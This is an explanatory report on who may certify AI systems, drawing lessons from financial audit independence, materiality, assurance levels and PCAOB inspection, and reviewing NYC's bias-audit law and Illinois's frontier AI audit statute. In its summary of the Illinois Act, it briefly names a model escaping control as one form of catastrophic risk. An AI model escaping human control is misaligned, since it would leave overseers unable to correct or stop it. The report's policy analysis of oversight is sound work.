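# Who may certify AI systems: what auditor independence and the expectation gap in financial audit teach

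## What an audit is and why AI companies are being asked for one

An audit is an outsider's examination of something a company claims about itself, and it ends in a written conclusion that other people can rely on. The best-known kind is the financial audit, in which an outside accountant examines a company's financial statements and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. Shareholders and lenders never see the company's books, so the opinion is often their only independent evidence that the figures are sound. British law first required companies to appoint auditors in the 1840s, and American law has required audits of public companies since the 1930s.

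Customers, regulators and the public are in a similar position with AI companies. A developer knows how its model behaved in testing and whether its staff followed its safety rules, while outsiders mostly know what the developer chooses to publish. An AI auditor is an outside person or body that examines an AI system or its developer and reports to others who rely on the result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives two reasons to prefer outside assessors to a company's own reviewers: they may have fewer conflicts of interest, and they bring expertise and methods the company may lack.

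### The three parties

Every audit has three parties: a company responsible for the thing being examined, an auditor who examines it, and outsiders who use the result. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide, issued it as the standard for auditing anything other than past financial results. The outsiders get assurance, which is the confidence that an independent examiner's report gives to people who did not examine the thing themselves. According to the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), an engagement meets the international framework only if at least one user is someone other than the company. A security firm that attacks a model and reports only to the developer's engineers is therefore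 doing consulting.

Either the company or the users may hire the auditor, and neither the company nor the auditor may know some of the users, as when the company posts the report on its website. In that case, according to ICAEW, auditors accept the work only if they can identify a typical user, such as an investor, because otherwise they may not know which criteria suit the job. Criteria are the standards an auditor uses to judge what it examines, such as accounting rules or a safety framework. Choosing them is easier in finance, because investors want broadly the same information. But a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool and a legislator worried about bioweapons might both read an AI auditor's report, and one set of criteria is unlikely to suit both.

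Usually the company measures itself and the auditor checks the measurement. The IAASB calls this an attestation engagement, and an AI auditor who reviews a developer's own test report is doing one. In a direct engagement the auditor does the measuring, for example by running dangerous-capability tests on the developer's model and publishing the scores.

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) has $10 billion in yearly revenue. It makes 24 material changes a year to its deployed model, or about one every fifteen days. A change is material if it is large enough that an earlier audit finding may no longer hold. The developer's auditor has $50 million in yearly revenue, including $6 million from this audit, and carries $100 million of liability insurance. The auditor thus depends on this one client for 12% of its revenue, while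 the developer takes in the amount of the fee in a little over five hours.

### From engagement to opinion

The Center for Audit Quality's *In-Depth Guide to Public Company Auditing* (2011) describes the steps of an American financial audit. Before accepting a client, the audit firm typically runs background checks on senior managers. It also asks the previous auditor about management's integrity and any disagreements, and checks whether it has the expertise and whether any of its people have investments or relationships that would compromise their independence. The firm repeats these checks each year before continuing with the client.

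Planning comes next. The auditor settles what counts as material, which means deciding at what size an error would matter to a reader's decision. No fixed percentage governs this; the auditor asks what a reasonable investor would think important. The auditor then estimates where such errors are likely, using three risks:

- inherent risk, that an item contains an error before any of the company's checks operate;
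- control risk, that the company's checks fail to prevent or catch it;
- detection risk, that the auditor's own tests miss it.

In the textbook model, audit risk is the product of inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. If inherent risk and control risk are both 0.5, there is a 0.25 chance that a material error reaches the accounts. An auditor who wants no more than a 0.05 chance of passing accounts with such an error must keep detection risk at or below 0.2. Detection risk is the only one of the three that the auditor can change, by testing more or testing better.

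Auditors test only a sample of transactions, usually not even a majority, because checking every one would cost too much and delay publication, according to the Center for Audit Quality. They bring in specialists, such as actuaries or valuers, when needed. If the auditor and management disagree over the accounts, the dispute goes to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. An auditor who is still dissatisfied may resign, inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or do both. Otherwise, the audit ends with a public report containing the auditor's opinion.

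### What the auditor's words promise

In ordinary speech, to certify something is to vouch that it is true. An opinion is only a qualified person's judgement that the accounts conform to the criteria in all material respects. American accountants adopted standard wording along these lines in January 1934, with the New York Stock Exchange's approval. But the terms never fully separated. The American Institute of Accountants (1934) called the form a "report or certificate", and a speaker from the SEC was still discussing "accountants' certificates" in 1937. AI laws add further names, so for simplicity this report uses "certificate" for any favourable written conclusion by an outside examiner on which others rely, whatever its legal name.

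Opinions also differ in strength. Under the IAASB standard, an auditor giving reasonable assurance reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states that, in its opinion, the developer followed its safety framework in all material respects. An auditor giving limited assurance does less work and accepts a higher risk, so it reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the developer had failed to follow the framework. A hurried reader could easily think the two conclusions mean the same thing. The amount of work behind limited assurance can vary a good deal, provided it raises users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". A financial audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute.

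The expectation gap is the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what it sees them deliver. Christensen et al. (2016), who surveyed investors and audit professionals, cite earlier research showing that the two groups expect different things of an audit.

### Finding a breach and reporting it

An audit opinion is useful only if the auditor would have given a different one had the facts been bad. Accountants' codes try to ensure this by requiring auditors to be independent. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means that no outside influence compromises the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity or objectivity had been compromised.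 An auditor whose husband owns shares in the client may be honest and still lack independence in appearance. The code requires both because outsiders cannot observe an auditor's state of mind and have to rely on facts they can check, such as shareholdings.

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, put the same concern in the form of a probability. Audit quality, on this definition, is the joint probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and "report the breach". In symbols:

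quality = P(auditor finds the breach) × P(auditor reports it, having found it)

Suppose an auditor has a 0.8 probability of finding a breach and a 0.5 probability of reporting a breach it has found. Audit quality, the probability that a breach is both found and reported, is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Out of 100 breaches, the auditor finds 80 on average and reports 40. Vortelinos and Papaioannou (2025) explain in *External Audit Quality*, their review of the field, that the first probability depends on the auditor's competence and the second on its independence. Strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. If this auditor found every breach but still reported only half of them, quality would rise to 0.5. If it instead reported everything it found, with no gain in skill, quality would rise to 0.8.

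The 0.8 is one minus the detection risk of 0.2 in the planning example, and the two examples together show how much less a reader can learn from a clean opinion when the auditor lacks independence. Before the audit, the chance of a material error was one in four. If the auditor reports everything it finds and raises no false alarms, a clean opinion lowers that chance to one in sixteen. If it reports only half of what it finds, a clean opinion lowers the chance only to one in six. The two opinions would be worded identically, so readers have to guess at the auditor's candour from what they can see. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, argue that readers go by the audit firm's name.

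DeAngelo thought that the size of the firm was informative too. In Simunic and Stein's account of the argument, auditors bid low to win a client and recover the loss through higher profits in later years, so the client can threaten to take those profits away by changing auditors. But an auditor with many other clients could lose them all if it is caught keeping quiet about a breach, and that risk acts as a bond. The invented auditor would be risking the profit on $44 million of other work to protect the profit on $6 million. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that the learning curve behind the argument exists, and that the argument was vague about how a firm's size affects its chance of discovering a breach. Later research has generally credited larger firms with better audits, according to Vortelinos and Papaioannou, but resources and standardised methods may explain that just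 as well as fear of losing clients does.

Real failures involve both factors. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) collected the allegations against auditors in 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 investor lawsuits. The most common, in 200 cases, was a failure to gather enough sound evidence; lack of independence from the client appeared in 122. One case usually contains several allegations, and most cases ended in settlements, so these are accusations more than findings. The categories also overlap, since an auditor who would rather not find problems can look less hard for them. The paper also notes disagreement about what makes an audit good. In a survey by Christensen et al., individual investors looked for competence, while professionals looked for compliance with auditing standards. That difference matters for AI because there are barely any standards for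 an auditor to comply with.

### Ten dates

Several of the American dates below come from the speech *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests* by a board member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB registers and inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

- **1844:** Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act obliges companies to appoint auditors.
- **1896:** New York becomes the first US state to license public accountants.
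- **1903:** An American public company publishes audited financial statements for the first time.
- **1933:** The US Securities Act makes independent audits compulsory for public companies.
- **1934:** American accountants and the New York Stock Exchange settle a standard form of audit report.
- **1939:** After a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, the profession begins a numbered series of statements on audit procedure with the American Institute of Accountants' *Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1939).
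- **1970s:** Under pressure from Congress, American audit firms start reviewing one another's work.
- **2001–2002:** Enron and WorldCom go bankrupt amid accounting scandals, their auditor Arthur Andersen collapses, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act creates the PCAOB.
- **July 2026:** Illinois becomes the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, as the law firm Cooley (2026) reports.
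- **September 2026:** Six AI companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House that covers audits, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### What an AI audit can examine

An "AI audit" can examine any of three different objects. One is the model itself, the trained system before anyone builds a product on it. The auditor tests what the model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it will help someone make a weapon. This work is technically difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts agree little on which risks matter most or how they might arise.

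A deployed product includes a model and everything around it, including instructions, filters, user accounts and the particular people who use it. Two California bills on companion chatbots would require independent audits to help protect children. Each had passed one house of the legislature by early August 2026, according to a tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026). A product auditor can examine age checks and what the chatbot tells a fourteen-year-old, which a test of the model alone would not cover.

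An auditor can also examine the company's safety practices, including whether it ran the tests it promised and whether anyone had the authority to stop a release. The Illinois law takes this approach. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the law's audits as checks on whether companies comply with their own standards. The counterpart in finance is the internal control audit, which examines the processes that keep a company's reporting accurate rather than the figures themselves.

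How useful a favourable conclusion is to a particular reader depends on what the auditor examined. The hypothetical developer might follow every procedure in its framework and still release a dangerous model because the framework was weak. It might also pass a model test in January and change the model twice by February, so the result may no longer apply.

### The position in December 2026

Laws and pledges have now made these choices urgent. Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). California's governor has signed two bills that provide for third-party verification organizations and a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organizations, as several state laws and proposals call recognised AI auditors, and a draft federal bill would have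 Washington license them. In Europe, the AI Act already requires conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, for certain high-risk systems. The nearest deadline is in the White House accord, under which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work.

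People disagree about whether anyone is ready to do that work. NetChoice, a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that audits of frontier models have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, so companies would be penalised for failing an impossible test. The history of financial audit partly supports this objection. Congress made audits compulsory in 1933, six years before the profession began issuing numbered statements on procedure, so unsettled methods did not prevent a mandate. But by then New York had been licensing accountants for 37 years, and auditors could judge companies' books against accounting principles, however loose. AI auditors are starting with much less in the way of licensing or agreed principles.

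## Deciding what the auditor attests to

The accounting principles of the early 1930s were loose because American companies largely chose their own methods. Suppose a company paid $1 million for a machine that would last ten years. It might charge $100,000 against profit every year, or charge nothing until it replaced the machine. An auditor could check every sum in either set of accounts and still have no basis for saying which profit was right.

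The American Institute of Accountants and the New York Stock Exchange let companies choose their own accounting methods within broad limits, provided they disclosed their choices and kept to them from year to year. Common rules came gradually. A committee of the Institute began issuing accounting bulletins in 1939, and an independent body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), has set the rules since 1973. So for some years American auditors judged companies partly by criteria the companies had chosen themselves, roughly as AI auditors do now.

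A balance sheet also describes a company at the close of one day, so the auditor knows which cash and debts to check. A deployed model has no closing date, and the hypothetical developer changes its model so often that its auditor has to name the version and settings it examined.

### How large an error matters

Auditors also needed a way to ignore trivial errors. A common rule of thumb treats an error as immaterial if it is smaller than 5% of pre-tax income. For a company that really earned $1 billion before tax, the threshold is $50 million. If the company reports $1.04 billion, the $40 million error falls below the threshold. But if analysts had forecast $1.03 billion, that error makes the company appear to have beaten a forecast it actually missed.

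The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) dealt with a similar case, in which errors overstated net income by 4% and both management and the auditor called them immaterial. The staff accepted a 5% threshold as a first step but found no basis in law or the accounting literature for relying on it alone. A small error may be material if it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, turns a loss into a profit, raises managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction. Auditors must also add errors together, since several small ones can mislead as much as a large one.

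Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, complained that some companies exploited the threshold by deliberately recording errors just under a percentage ceiling and then excusing them as too small to matter. "Materiality is not a bright line cutoff of three or five percent," he said in a speech quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*. The SEC's chief accountant described the bulletin as a reminder that broke no new ground, and the FASB had already refused in 1980 to write a general formula for materiality.

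Judgement can be abused too. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson read companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. In most cases, managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in several periods. The SEC had asked questions in these cases, so they may not be typical. But a threshold at least makes managers explain why they want an exception.

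AI auditors have no equivalent starting point, and a percentage would be a poor one. If a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests and users send two million of them a year, 2,000 get through. Whether that matters depends on what the answers contain, and even one might be enough to matter. A threshold based on consequences makes more sense, but the auditor then has to estimate how likely those consequences are, and accountants' experience gives little help with that.

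### Four possible subjects

An AI auditor could attest that a developer followed its own safety framework. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have required an audit of this kind every year. This is the easiest audit to start with because the criteria already exist and fit the developer's models, and the auditor can check most of them from logs, documents and interviews without first settling which risks matter most. The audit also gives the developer's public promises some force.

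The weakness is that the company writes the criteria it is audited against. Suppose the hypothetical developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 20% on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and a new model scores 26%. If the developer raises the threshold to 30% and releases the model without the safeguards, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance. This approach also rewards vagueness, because an auditor can rarely show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The 1930s remedy of disclosure and consistency would expose the change of threshold, but it would not fix a framework that was weak from the start.

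Auditing compliance with a statute holds every developer to the same criteria and prevents developers from rewriting them. But legislators then have to write requirements that an auditor can test, for a technology whose risks experts still dispute. They will be tempted to require paperwork, and the auditor may then confirm that a risk assessment exists without judging its quality. Legislators may instead require a narrow measure that is easy to calculate.

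Measured results on stated tests depend less on the company's account of itself, and a second auditor can repeat the measurements. But readers may take the results to cover more than the auditor tested, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call an abstraction error in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The developer may relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may also guard its public product well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) exposed to theft, and a thief can run the weights without any of the tested safeguards. Even if a score of 26% on a bioweapons test is accurate, readers can't tell whether it is alarming unless somebody has established what score would be dangerous.

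Most outsiders would like an overall statement of risk. Financial auditors never took on anything that broad, so a company can receive a clean opinion and still be a terrible investment. To say that a developer's risks are low, an AI auditor would have to examine its unreleased models as well as its products, judge its security and management, and be confident that the developer had hidden nothing important. Auditors have no agreed criteria for weighing all that, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

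An auditor can combine these subjects. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and to judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. This is a sensible answer to the problem of companies writing their own criteria, but only where best practice is settled enough for the auditor to call a company's framework inadequate.

### New York City's early trial

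New York City requires an audit by law and specifies what the auditor must measure. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must obtain an independent "bias audit" every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, like this one, as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144, however, sets no minimum ratio. According to the NYC Department of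 Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to take any particular action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The formula is simple, but the result depends heavily on the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Suppose the 30% came from 1,000 women, of whom the tool selected 300, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate was 300 ÷ 1,200, or 25%, and the impact ratio was 0.625. If all 200 were women it selected, the rate was 500 ÷ 1,200, or about 42%, and the ratio was 1.04. The tool could therefore have a published ratio of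 0.75 when the true result was much worse for women, or when they were at no disadvantage at all.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) applied this calculation to the 116 audits they could find, which appeared in 44 reports. Among audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked demographic data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation rests on an extreme assumption, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others. The law also lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real records. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats applicants.

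Most of the employers studied in *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) had published no audit. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

The researchers could not conclude from these numbers that employers were widely breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion, for instance if the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. So two employers can use the same software, and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot check. A missing report may therefore mean that the employer broke the law, that it uses no such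 tool, or that it decided the law did not apply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so other industries may differ.

The published reports were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several of those auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding it could be rational, because a bad ratio is evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, while the maximum fine for a violation was $1,500 a day. The larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues looks worse, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, but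 the two findings are not directly comparable because each audit contains many ratios.

The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied on complaints to find offenders, yet 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to its 311 hotline never reached the department responsible. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

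The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The scope was also open to interpretation, which may have done more harm. Even a narrow law would have produced useful evidence if outsiders had known which employers were required to have an audit.

### What Illinois requires

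Illinois drew a clearer line in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The Act passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) traces much of the Act to laws in California and New York.

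Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must have itself audited if it meets two conditions:

- it has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning;
- it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The hypothetical developer, with $10 billion in revenue, easily passes the revenue test. Neither condition depends on how a company describes its own decisions. The state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed the disclosure statements the Act requires, so anyone will be able to check whether a company on the list has published its audit. The line is imperfect because outsiders cannot easily measure how much computing a developer used, and a company that builds an equally dangerous model with less computing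 does not have to be audited.

The auditor examines the developer's compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and manages models used only inside the company. The developer must also publish reports on new models and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve assistance with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes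 control.

Under the statute, the criteria are thus still the developer's own. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, but the Act does not set them. The developer that raised its bioweapons threshold from 20% to 30% would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. If it did, and its public statements were not misleading, the auditor could still find that it had complied. Some duties fall outside the audit, such as reporting serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and protecting whistleblowers.

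The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The report names the people who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest and sets out the methods and the information they reviewed. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material deviation", so auditors will have to develop their own rules of thumb, and developers will have reason to look for rules they can meet by a narrow margin.

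Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Where possible, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the same redactions apply if they ask for access. The developer must keep a complete copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

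Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

### How deep the audit goes

Two auditors can examine the same subject and give very different amounts of assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how thorough an audit was. Their dates and cost estimates are from January 2026, and they call the cost estimates very uncertain.

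| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through its programming interface; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the systems' inner workings; test logs, safety documents and staff in several departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
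| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, any decision or process, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose the hypothetical developer promises a bioweapons test before each of the 24 changes it makes a year, but staff skip one test and the records wrongly show it as done. An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss this, because it examines one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. It can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, or glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit in some other fields.

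An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads records of release decisions, asks staff what really happened and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. If it picked six of the 24 changes at random, it would have a 25% chance of including the one without a test. An audit at this level can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the sample is representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

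At AAL-3 the auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them and can look into anything, so it should notice the missing test whichever release it affected. It could still be fooled if the company had tampered with the monitoring system. AAL-4 addresses that possibility by having several independent teams check hardware and records that are hard to forge, and by offering insiders rewards for reporting hidden computing or theft. Only evasion methods that the system's designers had never imagined, or unknown flaws in the cryptography, should defeat it. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level from arms control and suggest that it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

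They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Some of them work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. The recommendation is still modest, because neither level gives much protection against a company that sets out to deceive, whereas financial auditors have to plan for fraud as well as honest error. The hypothetical developer's $6 million fee might cover the estimated cost of an AAL-3 audit, but nobody could yet provide one in January 2026.

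Illinois does not require any particular level of assurance. The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier models. One auditor might spend three weeks reading a developer's documents, another might spend ten months repeating the developer's tests, and both could report substantial compliance. A reader would have to look for the difference in the auditors' descriptions of their methods, which the developer might have redacted.

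## Admitting auditors to practice and inspecting their work

When readers cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one, somebody has to judge the auditor for them. In finance, this began in the 1890s with control over who could use the title of certified public accountant. American law added regular public inspection of auditors' work only in 2002, and most American plans for AI auditors do not yet include it.

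### From a protected title to public inspectors

New York's 1896 law let the Regents, who govern education in the state, examine candidates and award the title of certified public accountant. Candidates had to be over 21 and of good moral character. The Regents could excuse established accountants from the examination, and could revoke a certificate for cause. People without the title could still audit accounts. Clients could now tell who held a certificate, but nobody checked the work certificate holders went on to do.

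In 1933, the Senate banking committee held hearings on the bill that became the Securities Act. Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, urged the committee to require independent audits. He explained that public accountants audited companies' controllers, the employees in charge of the books. Senator Alben Barkley asked him, "Who audits you?" and Carter replied, "Our conscience."

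Senators discussed giving the work to government auditors, but Congress chose private ones. The Act required companies selling securities to the public to file accounts certified by "an independent public or certified accountant", so the accountant did not need to hold the state title. The SEC, which Congress created a year later, could bar an accountant from practising before it, but generally acted only after something had gone wrong.

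In the 1970s, after a run of corporate failures, congressional investigators threatened the profession with direct regulation. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) responded in 1977 by setting up a section for firms that audited public companies. Members had to let another accounting firm review their quality controls every three years. The reviewers understood the work, but they came from competing firms that faced reviews of their own, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean review, which Andersen published in January 2002, a month after its client Enron filed for bankruptcy.

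The Sarbanes-Oxley Act ended this arrangement for auditors of public companies. They must now register with the PCAOB, which inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years. It can fine firms and bar them from auditing public companies. The SEC appoints the board and approves its budget, which public companies and brokers fund through a levy. Audit firms therefore cannot choose their inspectors or negotiate what the inspectors are paid.

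### How an inspection works

PCAOB inspectors choose a sample of a firm's completed audits. They pick most of the sample because something looks risky, such as an asset that is hard to value, and the rest at random. In each audit they concentrate on a few areas, where they read the working papers (the auditor's record of what it tested and concluded) and question the people who did the work. They assess whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, without auditing the company again. They put any criticisms to the firm in writing and consider its reply before the board publishes a report.

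The board at first withholds any criticism in that report of the firm's general quality controls, and publishes it only if the firm fails to fix the problem within twelve months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it also keeps clients and investors from learning about weaknesses while they matter most.

The headline deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed without enough evidence to support its opinion. PCAOB staff put it at 40% for inspections in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The four largest American firms did better, with 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. A deficiency does not mean that the accounts were wrong, and because inspectors look for risky audits, the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these auditors had licences, detailed standards and two decades' experience of inspection. AI auditors mostly lack all three, so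 they are unlikely to do better.

Inspection also deters bad audits, and it deters them more when inspectors come more often. If the hypothetical AI auditor does eight audits a year and faces the PCAOB's timetable for small firms, inspectors visit once every three years and read two of that year's eight audits, chosen at random. The chance that they read a particular audit is 1/3 × 2/8, or one in twelve. If the auditor saved $500,000 by skipping tests, the fine would have to be $6 million, its whole fee for auditing the developer, for the expected penalty to equal the saving. Inspectors would be more likely to read a bad audit if they chose risky audits instead. But the developer would make 72 material changes to its model between visits, so by the time an inspector found a bad audit, the system it covered might no longer exist.

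### Evidence that inspection improves audits

The effect of inspection is hard to isolate because it began in the United States alongside the other Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors must register with the PCAOB, but China and several European countries refused to let its inspectors in. The PCAOB could therefore inspect some auditors but not others, even though they did the same kind of work under the same American rules.

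In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux compared auditors open to inspection with auditors in countries that refuse inspectors. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated earnings. Auditors' desire to protect themselves could explain the extra warnings, but it less easily explains the cleaner accounts. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ from others in many ways, but Lamoreaux found no difference in audit quality between the groups before inspections began, which makes inspection the likelier cause.

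In 2022 China gave way and allowed PCAOB inspectors full access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reported on. The sample was tiny and they had chosen it for risk, but that is still a very bad result.

In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox studied how auditors respond to criticism from inspectors. The number of deficiencies inspectors found varied across firms and years. DeFond and Lennox compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all firms in a given year, to separate the response to criticism from general trends. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's internal control audits, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on clients' controls.

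Auditors also issued more of those opinions to clients whose accounts contained errors at the time, so they were not simply failing more clients to please the inspectors. Their fees rose too, which suggests that they did more work. This is the more encouraging study for AI, because an internal control audit resembles an audit of a developer's safety practices. But errors in accounts eventually come to light, which let DeFond and Lennox identify the clients that deserved a bad opinion. A developer with weak safety practices may go for years without an accident, and nobody will know whether its auditor was too lenient.

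### What inspectors missed

Carillion, a British construction and outsourcing company, collapsed in January 2018 with liabilities of nearly £7 billion and £29 million in cash. KPMG had audited it throughout its existence. When the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, inspected KPMG's 2016 audit of the company, KPMG staff gave the inspectors meeting minutes and other papers they had created retrospectively. KPMG paid £14.4 million in 2022 for misleading inspectors about this audit and another, and £21 million in 2023 for failings in the Carillion audits themselves.

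KPMG's American firm had cheated in a different way. Former PCAOB employees helped some of its partners obtain confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were about to examine, and the partners used the lists to improve the paperwork. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 over this and over cheating in internal training exams. Inspectors who rely on documents need some assurance that the documents are genuine and that the firm did not know in advance which ones would be examined.

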